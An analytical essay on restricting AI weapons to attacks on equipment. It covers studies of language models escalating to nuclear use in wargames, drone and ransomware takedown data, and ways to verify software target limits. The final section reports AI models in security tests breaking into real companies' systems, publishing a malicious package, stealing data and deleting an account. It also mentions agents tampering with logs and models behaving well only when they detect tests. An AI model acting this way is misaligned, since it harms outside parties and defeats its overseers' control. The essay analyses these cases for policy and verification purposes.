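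Ukraine has already attacked such equipment. Its drones damaged a Russian early-warning radar at Armavir in May 2024 and destroyed long-range bombers at several bases in June 2025. Russia responded to the second attack with heavy missile and drone strikes on Ukrainian cities but did not use nuclear weapons. This is only partly reassuring, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so Russia could not mistake its drones for the start of a Ukrainian nuclear attack. Russia might interpret the same damage very differently if the United States had caused it.

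In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer tested cyberattacks on nuclear command systems in a crisis game with 580 players. Players who feared that their own systems were vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons. The greater danger came from players who had a cyber weapon against the other side's command system and trusted it too much, which made them more willing to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. Vulnerability had a slower effect by encouraging some players to delegate launch authority or experiment with automation.

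A denial-only limit would offer no protection here, since a warning radar is a military object that the adversary is using. An AI system would need a separate list of equipment it must never touch. Governments would struggle to write this list because they keep secret which satellites and networks carry nuclear orders. A cyber defender that followed an intruder from server to server could enter such a network without knowing it.

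### Would AI systems hold back?

People chose the response in all these cases and experiments. AI systems that choose responses themselves may not share the human reluctance to go to war over a machine. The first well-known test came in 2024, when Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models that are now obsolete in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

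*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models. In 21 simulated crises, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers, against each other and copies of themselves. On each turn, each side predicted the other's next move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident or a misunderstood order.

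Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of games reached the level of threatening a strategic nuclear attack. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated its lesser choices.

GPT-5.2 changed most when it faced a deadline, using tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a time limit. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so the scenarios may also have affected its behaviour. In one of the deadline games, GPT-5.2 described its nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets", but restricting the targets of an attack doesn't restrict its size.

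The design of the games probably made the models more aggressive. Each game had a winner, and GPT-5.2 lost every open-ended game it played against another model because it showed restraint. A model that treats the exercise as a contest has little reason to concede. But military users will also give their systems objectives and deadlines.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) uses separate questions instead of a continuing game. Researchers at CSIS and the company Scale AI published it in August. It contains 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The researchers varied the country in charge and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, for about 380,000 responses.

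In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose no escalation, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Models chose one of the two nuclear options in 8 per cent (ERNIE) to 23 per cent (GLM) of responses. Nearly all of these nuclear choices were threats. Each model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

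The rate of nuclear options depended heavily on which country the models advised, averaging 31 per cent across the models for North Korea and about 10 per cent for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by at most 8.3 percentage points.

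Models look far more restrained in the benchmark than in Payne's games, partly because each game gives them many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model that used them in 2 per cent of independent decisions would do so at least once in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged just under 16 turns. But the three models in his study used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 to 86 per cent of their games. Opponents who kept escalating and the aim of winning probably explain much of the remaining gap.

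Neither study included human players, so they can't show whether officers would have done better. Payne cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China, but it also used older models. Neither study tested whether models escalate less after losing a drone than after losing a crew. Researchers could test this cheaply by giving current models Lin-Greenberg's scenario thousands of times.

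Even the models that usually respond mildly are inconsistent. All five answers to the same prompt agreed for only 43 per cent of the benchmark's escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An operator who has seen a model respond mildly to an incident therefore can't assume it will respond mildly to the same incident again. Any AI system that chooses its own response needs a fixed limit on how severe that response can be, as well as a limit on what it may aim at.

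## How do adversaries adapt when only their tools are attacked?

Opponents of limiting AI systems to disabling tools expect defenders to have to destroy the same kinds of tools repeatedly, because the adversary keeps the people who know how to use new ones. Whether that happens depends on how quickly the adversary can replace them and whether the replacements are harder to stop.

### A simple model of replacement

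Suppose an adversary builds r drones a week and the defender removes a fraction d of its stock each week. A stock of S drones gains r and loses dS, so it stops changing when

r = dS, or S = r/d

If the adversary builds 100 drones a week (r = 100) and the defender destroys half the stock each week (d = 0.5), the stock settles at 200. Destroying 80% each week instead lowers it to 125. Halving production to 50, while still destroying half the stock, lowers it to 100. To reach 100 without cutting production, the defender would have to destroy the entire stock every week, and the adversary would still have the 100 drones it had just built.

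Measures against people would therefore be worth adding only if they slowed replacement. Arresting a malware author or frightening off recruits might slow it. But destroying a drone factory while it is empty would too, and a denial-only limit could allow that because the target is an object that supplies the attacks.

Killing crews reduces launches more than destroying drones does when the adversary has more drones than its crews can fly. If it has 200 drones and 15 crews, and each crew can fly 10 drones a week, it can launch 150 a week. Destroying 50 drones in storage would not lower that number, but killing three crews would cut it to 120 until new crews finish training. With 30 crews, the adversary could fly more drones than it has, so losing three crews would not reduce launches.

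The model's main weakness is treating r and d as fixed. A real adversary may build more drones, or redesign them so that the defender stops fewer. Russia launched more than 6,000 long-range drones at Ukraine in July 2025, up from a few hundred in July 2024. The model also leaves out the drones an adversary uses up in its own attacks, and the recruits who may join because the defender killed someone they knew.

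### From radio to fibre and onboard guidance

Small drones in Ukraine have changed quickly in response to jamming. In 2023, operators controlled most of them by radio. In May of that year, Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, many of them to electronic warfare. In February 2025 they estimated that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's small attack drones failed to reach their targets, for reasons including jamming, technical faults and pilot error.

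In the summer of 2024 Russia began using significant numbers of drones steered through a fibre-optic cable, notably against Ukrainian troops in Russia's Kursk region. Each drone unwinds a very thin cable as it flies and has no radio link to jam. Ukraine soon built its own. Early cables were about 10 kilometres long, and by late 2025 some exceeded 40. The cable adds weight and cost, can snag on trees, and can lead enemy soldiers back to the pilot.

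Both armies also turned to onboard guidance, which steers a drone to the target its pilot has chosen even if the link fails. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Hitting a target might then take only one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

If jammers that once removed half the adversary's stock each week now remove a quarter, the stock in the model doubles from 200 to 400. Defenders must then rely more on guns and interceptors, whose debris can fall on people. Jamming has also given both armies a strong reason to build drones that can finish an attack without a pilot. Attacking only tools can therefore encourage more autonomous weapons, although hunting pilots creates the same incentive.

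### What it costs to stop a drone

A defender can win every engagement and still run out of money. The cost per drone stopped is the price of a shot divided by the chance it works. The table uses rough 2025 prices and assumes interceptor drones succeed half the time and guided missiles and rockets 80 per cent of the time. It compares the resulting costs with the price of a Russian Shahed-type drone, about $35,000, though estimates vary widely.

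| Weapon | Price per shot | Cost per drone stopped | Compared with the Shahed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap Ukrainian interceptor drone | $2,500 | $5,000 | One-seventh |
| Merops interceptor drone | $15,000 | $30,000 | Slightly less |
| Laser-guided rocket | $30,000 | $37,500 | Slightly more |
| Short-range air-to-air missile | $450,000 | $562,500 | 16 times |
| Patriot missile | $4 million | $5 million | 143 times |

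The table leaves out the cost of radars, crews and flying a fighter jet. It also leaves out the damage the drone would have done, which can make even a Patriot worth firing. But a defender that mostly fires expensive missiles will probably run short of them before the attacker runs short of drones. Cheap interceptors reverse the attacker's advantage, so a policy of attacking only tools was much harder to sustain before armies had these interceptors.

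The comparison is worse near the front, where a simple attack drone costs about $500. Spending $5,000 to stop one is a poor trade unless it was about to hit a vehicle or a person. Soldiers there also use shotguns and hang nets over supply roads.

Killing a drone pilot can be much cheaper than destroying the drones. If a crew flies 10 drones a week and its replacement takes four weeks to train, one successful strike prevents 40 flights, and the attacker may need only a $500 drone. This is the best military argument against leaving pilots alone, but it holds only if the attacker can find the crew and no trained crew is waiting to take over.

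### Hunting the pilots

Russia's defence minister set up Rubicon in August 2024. Many analysts credit it with helping to cut the supply road to Ukrainian troops in Kursk early in 2025, shortly before those troops withdrew. Rubicon attacked both vehicles and drone crews there, and other Russian forces were also advancing, so it is hard to tell how much the attacks on crews contributed.

Ukraine also hunts drone pilots. In 2025 its points scheme, which lets units exchange confirmed hits for equipment, gave about twice as many points for killing a drone operator as for killing an infantryman. *Russia's Rubicon hunts Ukrainian drone pilots* (Zoria, 2026) reports that during an operation called Vivaldi, Ukraine's Third Army Corps used drones without limit against every Rubicon position it found. The corps's commander, Andrii Biletskyi, said Rubicon's morale fell sharply, but he was describing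 his own operation, and morale is hard to judge from the other side of the front.

*Ukraine says it struck four Russian drone control posts in a day* (Vivdych, 2026) reported in November that one of the posts belonged to Rubicon. Ukraine also struck a Rubicon base in occupied Berdiansk, 66 miles behind the front. *Ukraine Hits the COMMAND Network Behind Russia's Drone Attacks* (Smart and Pfarrer, 2026) relays Ukrainian reports that instructors were among the casualties, though nobody has verified the full damage. Killing instructors could have a longer effect than killing pilots, because new crews would then take longer to train.

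Ukraine also attacks Rubikon's equipment. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Confirms Total Destruction of Russia's Rubikon Drone Storage Near Volnovakha* describes a strike that an AI system limited to disabling equipment could have carried out. It is plausible but unproven that targeting pilots works better than destroying drones, because no public data compares how many Russian flights each approach prevented.

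Pilots also adapt by placing their antennas well away from their shelters, moving often, and sometimes controlling drones over the internet from far behind the front. Dowling's *Rubicon Reveals Limits of Russia's Drone Centralization* describes a "kill zone" that now reaches up to 25 kilometres from the front, which makes any position near the front dangerous. Onboard guidance also lets less experienced pilots hit their targets, so killing a skilled pilot will probably matter less as the guidance improves.

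### Takedowns, arrests and warnings

Researchers can measure adaptation better in cybercrime, because they can count attacks before and after the police act. "Booters" are websites that sell floods of internet traffic, often for $10 to $20 a month, to customers who want to knock someone else offline. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attack numbers after several police actions with the numbers expected from earlier trends and the time of year.

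| Event | What happened | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackForums, October 2016 | A hacking forum closed its booter market | 30% | 13 weeks |
| vDOS, December 2017 | A court sentenced a man linked to a booter | 24% | 3 weeks |
| Webstresser, April 2018 | Police seized a leading booter and arrested alleged administrators | 21% | 3 weeks |
| Mirai, October 2018 | A court sentenced a botnet's author, amid other police actions | 40% | 8 weeks |
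| Christmas 2018 | The FBI seized 15 domains and announced three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks |

Closing many attack-for-hire sites at once reduced attacks for longer than closing one. Court cases had no consistent effect, and the large fall in attacks after the Mirai sentencing may have had other causes. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent, presumably in revenge against the Dutch police who had led it. The takedowns also involved arrests, so the figures can't show how much of the effect came from removing the tools and how much from punishing the people behind them.

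From December 2017 to June 2018, the UK's National Crime Agency (NCA) bought search adverts warning British users that these attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing, while attacks on American ones grew faster than before. The adverts cost only a few thousand pounds, but the effect disappeared soon after they stopped. A warning isn't an attack on a tool, but it harms no one, so a sensible denial-only limit would let an AI system issue one.

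In December 2022, police seized 49 domains belonging to the 48 largest booters and arrested seven people. They seized another 13 domains in May 2023. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) found that the first wave cut attacks by 20 to 40 per cent for at most about six weeks. Attacks often fall around Christmas anyway, so the real effect may have been smaller. The second wave had little effect on attack numbers.

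Just over half of the booters seized in the first wave, in 2022, came back, typically within a day. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that one booter seized in 2018 had prepared for seizure by registering a replacement domain six months earlier and leaving it unused. But the 2022 replacements attracted 80 to 90 per cent fewer visits than the originals, and 23 booters never returned. All those seized in the second wave did return, perhaps because the less committed operators had already given up.

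The two waves of seizures were 142 days apart, so a booter that came back after one day could operate for nearly all of that time. If police could seize it again a day after each return, it would be offline half the time. AI could help by finding the new sites and preparing the evidence, though courts would still have to approve seizures quickly.

*What To Do Against Ransomware?*, by Meurs, Hoheisel and colleagues, recommends frequent small actions over a single large one. It examines 29 actions against ransomware groups, 17 of them against active groups. Eight of those 17 groups continued, seven stopped and two changed their names. Three of the four groups that faced both a takedown and arrests stopped, compared with two of the four that faced a takedown without arrests and one of the three that faced only arrests. These numbers are far too small to rank the methods, but they give little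 support to the idea that arrests stop groups when takedowns can't.

Takedowns also came sooner, on average 197 days after a group's first known victim, compared with 399 days for arrests and 727 for sanctions. Several groups had already stopped operating or changed their names by the time the penalties arrived.

### LockBit after the takedown

LockBit rented its ransomware to other criminals, called affiliates, who broke into organisations and usually paid the group a fifth of any ransom. In February 2024 an international police operation called Cronos seized 34 of LockBit's servers and took over the website where it published stolen data. Police also arrested two affiliates. The police used the captured site to expose other affiliates and to reveal that LockBit had broken its promises, according to SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate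 trust* (2026).

On 7 May the police named the group's leader as Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian, and three governments imposed sanctions on him. The NCA's *LockBit leader unmasked and sanctioned* reports that active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 since February, and that monthly LockBit attacks in the UK were down 73 per cent. Naming Khoroshev can't explain those falls, because they came first. But they don't show what seizures alone would have done either, because the February operation also involved arrests and exposure.

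LockBit was back online within a week of the police takedown. Its new site looked busy partly because it relisted old victims and claimed other groups' attacks. In May 2025 somebody hacked the group and leaked the database behind its new service. Gray, Manatova and colleagues, in *From Lamborghinis to Ladas*, calculated from it that 11.5 per cent of victims had paid, compared with 54 per cent before the takedown. Anyone could join the new service for $777, whereas earlier affiliates had paid thousands, so part of the decline may be because the new affiliates were less skilled. The takedown could itself have caused this, if more skilled criminals no longer trusted LockBit.

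The group has recovered further since then. RansomLook's *Lockbit5* counted 336 posts on the site for LockBit's latest version by 22 August 2026. IntelFusions' *LockBit leads a four-fold jump in Dutch leak-site listings* (2026) reports 26 and 33 claimed victims in consecutive weeks in June, then between four and ten a week from early August. These figures rely on the group's own claims, but it can still name dozens of victims in a month, so SC Media's headline is wrong to call it "dismantled".

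Other criminals have also filled the gap. *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (Palmer, 2026) describes a growing and more fragmented market, and *NCC Group Report Shows Persistent High Ransomware Activity* (SecurityInfoWatch, 2026) counts 749 incidents worldwide in May. *Assessing the Impact of Ransomware Interventions and Countermeasures* (Smeets, MacColl and colleagues) separates the effect on one group from the effect on the whole criminal market. Cronos badly damaged LockBit, but it is hard to see a lasting reduction in ransomware overall, even though the operation used penalties as well as denial.

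### Where banned users go

Someone who loses an account can open another in minutes, but bringing an audience along is harder. In *Disrupting hate* (2023), Meta researchers Daniel Robert Thomas and Laila Wahedi studied six occasions when Facebook removed the known members of a hate organisation. They found that the organisations' audiences afterwards saw and posted less hateful content on average. Hateful activity among the people closest to the removed members rose at first but later declined. The researchers studied only behaviour on Facebook, so they could not tell whether some audience members were spending their time somewhere worse.

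Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) followed two communities that left Reddit for their own websites, one of Donald Trump's supporters and one of "incels", men who blame women for their lack of sexual relationships. Both communities had fewer posts, active users and newcomers after the move, but the Trump supporters who moved showed more signs of hostility and radicalisation. Before the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, people also used the Trump supporters' new site to discuss travelling to Washington. A ban can therefore reduce a group's reach without making its remaining members less dangerous.

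In November 2019 Telegram and Europol, the EU's police agency, removed large numbers of channels and accounts run by supporters of Islamic State. Amarnath Amarasingam, Shiraz Maher and Charlie Winter (2021) found that the supporters' new channels did not last as long and spread their material less widely. Supporters tried several other apps but struggled to rebuild the same network. Telegram's continued removals probably mattered more than those in the first few days, as the replacement model predicts.

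Newer studies also find that bans reduce reach. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues examined 165 bans of 101 influencers and estimated that, after a year, the bans had reduced Google searches for the influencers by 63 per cent and visits to their Wikipedia pages by 43 per cent. Because these measures don't depend on any one social network, they partly account for followers who moved elsewhere. Stefan McCabe and colleagues (2024) found that misinformation on Twitter fell after the company banned about 70,000 accounts in January 2021, but they couldn't separate the effect of the bans from that of the Capitol attack.

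Some communities recover anyway. Vu and colleagues mention a harassment forum that recovered a few months after several technology companies tried to shut it down in late 2022. The forum had committed members and ran its own site. Losing an account does much more harm to influencers who depend on a platform to recommend them to strangers.

### Exploiting the limit

An adversary that knew about a denial-only limit could design its operations around it. The simplest way would be to keep a soldier beside every radar. This would protect the radar from a system that holds fire whenever it detects a person, but not from one that aims at the radar whoever is nearby, because the presence of enemy soldiers doesn't make the radar unlawful to attack.

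Adversaries that use civilians as shields are a harder problem. International humanitarian law forbids this, but the attacker may still have to call off the strike. An adversary can exploit that restraint whether or not AI systems are limited to disabling tools.

A stricter rule that protected all crewed equipment would be easier to exploit. An adversary could keep one sailor on each explosive boat until shortly before impact, endangering someone who would otherwise have stayed ashore. It might also have soldiers carry supplies on their backs, because AI systems could attack only vehicles. This would move fewer supplies, which helps the defender, but it would expose more people to ordinary weapons.

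Disguise is probably the more serious threat. For its attack on Russia's bomber bases in June 2025, Ukraine hid the drones in wooden cabins on lorries. A denial-only limit would have allowed a Russian AI system to destroy those lorries, but the system would have had to recognise them. The ICRC's proposed restriction to military objects by nature would have ruled them out as targets entirely. Russia could have set its systems to attack any similar lorry, but they would have destroyed many civilian ones.

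Online criminals already hide behind other people's routers and hacked accounts. Blocking a connection or message harms the owner less than disabling the router or banning the account, but the criminal can still use that router or account against someone else.

An adversary could also take advantage of its operators' safety. If AI systems never attacked pilots, an army could gather its pilots in one building near the front instead of hiding and moving them. This would be a serious risk, because an officer could still order a strike on the building. The exemption would help the adversary most when a battle was so fast, or jamming so heavy, that only AI systems could respond. Many ransomware criminals already have similar protection because they live in Russia and have little reason to fear extradition.

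### Can denial end a campaign?

The political scientist Robert Pape compared more than thirty bombing campaigns in *Bombing to Win* (1996). He concluded that bombing civilians rarely makes a government give in, because populations can endure great suffering and often blame the attacker. Bombing is more likely to succeed, he argued, if it convinces the government that its military plan will fail, which he called coercion by denial.

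His main example is Vietnam. American bombing from 1965 to 1968 failed to stop North Vietnam's support for a guerrilla war that needed few supplies. In 1972 North Vietnam invaded the South with tanks and artillery, which needed fuel and ammunition, and bombing helped stop the offensive. Michael Horowitz and Dan Reiter (2001) tested a larger set of campaigns statistically and also found that success depended on the opponent's military vulnerability, not on the vulnerability of its civilians.

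Pape's findings give only limited support for a denial-only limit, because what he calls denial includes killing soldiers, and the 1972 bombing killed many people. His findings are better evidence against punishing civilians than against attacking drone pilots. They also suggest that attacking tools works best when the adversary depends on something expensive or hard to replace. LockBit's servers and reputation fit that description better than a booter's domain name.

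Critics of denial reply that an adversary can keep attacking as long as it can sustain the losses. Germany fired thousands of V-1 flying bombs at southern England in the summer of 1944. By late August the defenders were destroying most of those that approached, but the main campaign ended only when Allied armies overran the launch sites in France. American and allied ships shot down many of the drones and missiles that Yemen's Houthis began firing at shipping in late 2023, but the attacks continued.

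Harming the adversary didn't reliably end the Houthis' attacks on shipping either. The United States bombed them heavily from March to May 2025 and killed some of their fighters. A truce then covered American ships, but in July the Houthis sank two merchant ships belonging to other countries.

Denying adversaries their tools can sometimes end a campaign. Collier and colleagues cite research on aircraft hijackings from 1931 to 2003, which found that metal detectors and tougher enforcement significantly reduced them. Metal detectors keep weapons from hijackers without hurting anyone, and they work because every passenger has to walk through them. Defenders against drones and ransomware rarely have a checkpoint that every attacker must pass through.

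## Can anyone verify that a system attacks only tools?

Suppose an army buys an interceptor drone that the manufacturer promises will attack only other drones. The promise involves three claims: the engineers designed the drone to attack only tools, it does so in use, and someone outside the army can confirm both. Outsiders cannot confirm the design without access to the parts and code, or the behaviour without access to trials and field records, and armies are least willing to give that access during a war.

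### How many clean trials are enough?

The army could fly the interceptor at a test range among drones and realistic human dummies, and count a violation whenever it steers at a dummy. Suppose it records no violations in n independent trials. If the true violation rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5 per cent of the time satisfies

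(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a violation, the army can be 95 per cent confident that the true violation rate is below about 3/n. For 300 clean trials, that limit is 1 per cent. Lowering it to 0.01 per cent takes 30,000 clean trials, and a single violation in those 30,000 would raise it to about 0.016 per cent.

Over 2,000 engagements, roughly the number of drones the UAE has intercepted, a violation rate of 1 per cent would mean about 20 attacks on people. At 0.01 per cent, the chance of at least one attack on a person would be roughly one in five.

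The formula works only if the trials are independent. If the army flies 100 times over each of 300 scenes, and the software responds the same way each time it sees a scene, the 30,000 flights count as only 300 trials. Flights over an empty range don't count, because the interceptor had nobody to attack. The most useful trials would apply the walk-away test, with a dummy pilot moving away from the drone's controller in varied clothing, light and weather.

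A clean record also applies only to conditions like those in the trials. Suppose the army tested in summer, and a tenth of its later engagements take place over snow. The trials put no limit on the violation rate over snow, so in the worst case the overall rate could exceed 10 per cent, a thousand times the tested limit. The ICRC warns that changed surroundings can also invalidate the legal judgements a user made when activating a weapon.

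An opponent who wants the system to fail will look for its rarest mistakes. Suppose a certain pattern on a backpack makes the software classify the wearer as a drone, and one random scene in 100,000 contains a similar pattern. The army would have about a 74 per cent chance of missing the problem in 30,000 random trials. An opponent who discovered the pattern could print it on a thousand backpacks.

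A language model may also detect that it is being tested, which METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, calls evaluation awareness. A model that behaved well only when it noticed a test could pass any number of trials. Evidence from use outside the laboratory helps with this problem. METR was more confident that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of catastrophe because the public had already used it for weeks without a major incident. A weapon can build a similar record only through use in real conflicts, where its mistakes could harm people.

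### When does an update need a new legal review?

Additional Protocol I requires states to review whether using a new weapon would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The ICRC argues that reviewers can do this for an autonomous weapon only if they can understand and predict how it will work in its expected use. It also holds that a state must review a weapon again after any change to its function or effects, including when machine learning changes how it selects or engages targets.

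On that standard, a battery-management update would not need a new review, but a retrained image classifier or a longer target list would. A new camera probably would too, even if nobody touched the classifier, because the classifier would receive different images.

Each of these changes also resets the count of clean trials to zero. A team that retrained its classifier every two weeks would need more than 2,000 trials a day to keep the limit at 0.01 per cent. Simulation could supply that many, but the results would hold only as far as the simulation resembled the battlefield. Regression testing, in which engineers rerun a fixed set of difficult cases after every change, takes less work. It catches old mistakes that have returned, but not new ones. The Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons required this testing for critical safety features.

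A legal review doesn't enforce a denial-only limit, because enemy soldiers are lawful targets and a drone that hunts them could pass. Governments also review their own weapons and do not have to publish the results. A government that adopted the limit would also have to review whether the weapon can engage a person at all.

### Changing one line in a target list

A camera-guided interceptor finds objects in the image, labels each one, compares the labels with a list of permitted targets, and steers to keep the chosen object in the centre of the picture. The steering works the same way whatever the label is. If someone adds "person" to the list and removes any minimum altitude, the interceptor can chase people. The classifier may already recognise people, since engineers need that ability to make the interceptor avoid them, and an attacker could use the same ability to target them.

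Limits in hardware are harder to remove.

| Limit | Example | How to remove it | What an inspector could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Payload** | A net instead of an explosive charge | Fit a warhead | The net launcher |
| **Sensor** | A seeker that detects only radar signals | Fit a camera and new guidance | The seeker |
| **Range of movement** | A metal stop that keeps a gun pointing above the horizon | Cut off the stop | The stop |
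| **Target list** | Software that accepts drones and rejects people | Edit a file | Nothing from the outside |
| **Permitted area** | Software that refuses to attack beyond set coordinates | Edit the coordinates | Nothing from the outside |

An army has to change hardware one weapon at a time, and the changes are visible, whereas it can send a new target list to thousands of drones overnight. But hardware limits also make a weapon less useful. For example, a gun that can't point below the horizon can't hit a drone skimming the ground. These limits can also protect people less than they seem to. A two-kilogram interceptor without a warhead, flying at 80 metres a second, carries about 6,400 joules, roughly twice the energy of a standard NATO 7.62 mm rifle bullet as it leaves the barrel.

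Software limits need protection against editing. A manufacturer can compute a hash of the software, which changes if anyone alters a single bit, and sign it with a secret key. A chip in the drone checks the signature at start-up and blocks any software that fails the check. The signed package has to include the target list and the trained classifier, or a soldier could replace them without touching the rest of the program.

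A valid signature shows only that whoever holds the key approved the software, so an army that holds the key can approve a new target list whenever it likes. An international inspector could hold a second key, but few governments would give foreigners a veto over weapon updates during a war. More realistically, the army could deposit a hash of each approved version, which inspectors could use to check the software on randomly chosen drones. If 300 drones all match, the inspectors can be 95 per cent confident that less than about 1 per cent of the stock had different software on the day of the visit.

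### Glass boxes

The most detailed proposal for checking such weapons is still Gubrud and Altmann's *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013). Under the treaty they proposed, a human would select every target. They would have exempted some supervised defences against incoming missiles and shells, but never allowed autonomous attacks on people.

They accepted that nobody could prove the absence of an autonomous mode. Converting a weapon might take only a software switch, and they called verification of its non-existence "virtually impossible" as well as too intrusive for governments to accept. They therefore proposed checking individual attacks afterwards with a "glass box", a recorder whose hardware and software are open to inspection:

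1. The operator's console records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, and the commands. The operator and the commander each carry a physical key that identifies them, and the weapon won't work without the keys.
2. The glass box stores a hash of that record and the time of the command. The state keeps the record itself.
3. The console's box sends the hash and time to a second box on the weapon, which separately records when the weapon fires.
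4. Inspectors visit periodically to collect the hashes and check the boxes.
5. If someone alleges an illegal attack, the state can produce the original record. Inspectors check that it matches the hash and that the command came before the shot.

The hashes reveal no military secrets, and a state could use its records to refute a false accusation. Checking a denial-only limit would also require the box to seal the last images from the weapon's sensor, the label the software assigned to the target, and the hash of the software version.

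A matching hash proves that nobody has altered a record since the box sealed it, but not that the record was true, because an army could feed a false picture to the camera. A drone that explodes on its target also destroys its own box, so it would have to transmit the last images before impact, and jamming could prevent that. Gubrud and Altmann wanted states to register every remotely operated weapon. That is harder to imagine now than it was in 2013, because Ukraine makes millions of small drones a year.

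The logs must also be stored where the AI system can't reach them. Greenblatt (2026), who helped investigate a hacking incident at OpenAI, reported that AI agents cheating on a security test tried to tamper with its logs.

Fujimoto and Benz (2026) are pessimistic about checking the software directly. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, they argue that AI has no equivalent to the physical measurements used to verify limits on nuclear weapons. For example, a 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside, so inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. Researchers are trying to reverse-engineer neural networks into parts that people can understand, but these methods do not yet produce evidence that experts on all sides would accept.

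That is a strong objection to any treaty that depends on reading a model's intentions. It matters less for a net launcher or a metal stop, which inspectors can check by looking.

### Do language models choose lawful targets?

If nobody can read a model's aims from its code, evaluators can instead watch what it chooses. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each one, copies of a single model led six invented countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose three actions a turn from a list of 30. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as a power facility, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

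| Result | Gemini 2.5 | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | 17% | About a third | 67% |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 0.90 | 1.50 | 3.47 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 14.77 | 16.83 | 17.43 |

Drinkall also gave each dual-use or civilian target an expected number of civilian casualties, based on the average of three real attacks. The values ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city. Drinkall calculated the average per strike and the worst single strike in each simulation. Llama averaged 28.4 expected casualties per strike and Gemini 17.6. Across all the models, the average rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a short test would have made them look safer than a long one.

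The models did avoid civilian targets to some extent. Six countries taking three actions a turn for 14 turns make 252 choices, and random selection would have produced about 42 civilian strikes per simulation. But the violations were clustered. All 27 of Gemini's civilian strikes occurred in five of its 30 simulations. A tester who ran three Gemini simulations would have about a 58 per cent chance of seeing no civilian strikes in up to 756 choices. If the strikes had been independent, that chance would be about 7 per cent. Testers should therefore count whole simulations as trials, not single decisions.

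Half the actions available in the benchmark were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and no human officers played for comparison. All three models are also well behind those of late 2026. And the benchmark measures compliance with the law of war, not with a denial-only limit. It gives military targets no casualty value, so a model could bomb command bunkers full of soldiers every turn and get a perfect score.

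### Four break-ins during security tests

Some of the AI models that entered outside companies' systems during security tests in 2026 were Anthropic's. Anthropic reported three incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth that it had missed in its first search. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic examined why the models had entered these systems.

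In all four incidents, the task was to find a secret on a fictional company's network. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The instructions didn't list which systems the model was allowed to attack.

- **Claude Mythos 5** uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a security company's live database.
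- **Claude Opus 4.7** found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded user data and deleted an account.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test machine shut down. It decided that the internet was a sealed replica and broke into a neighbouring system, but stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried repeatedly to abandon the task. The command to do so didn't work, and it went on to break into someone else's machine.

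Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model the same evidence piece by piece, the copies classified 79 per cent of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly labelled the evidence as real in about 1 per cent of its actions.

Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to the PyPI plan, and added stronger signs that the target was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent. But it took the prohibited actions about 45 per cent of the time with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using the original route, and even then it sometimes looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

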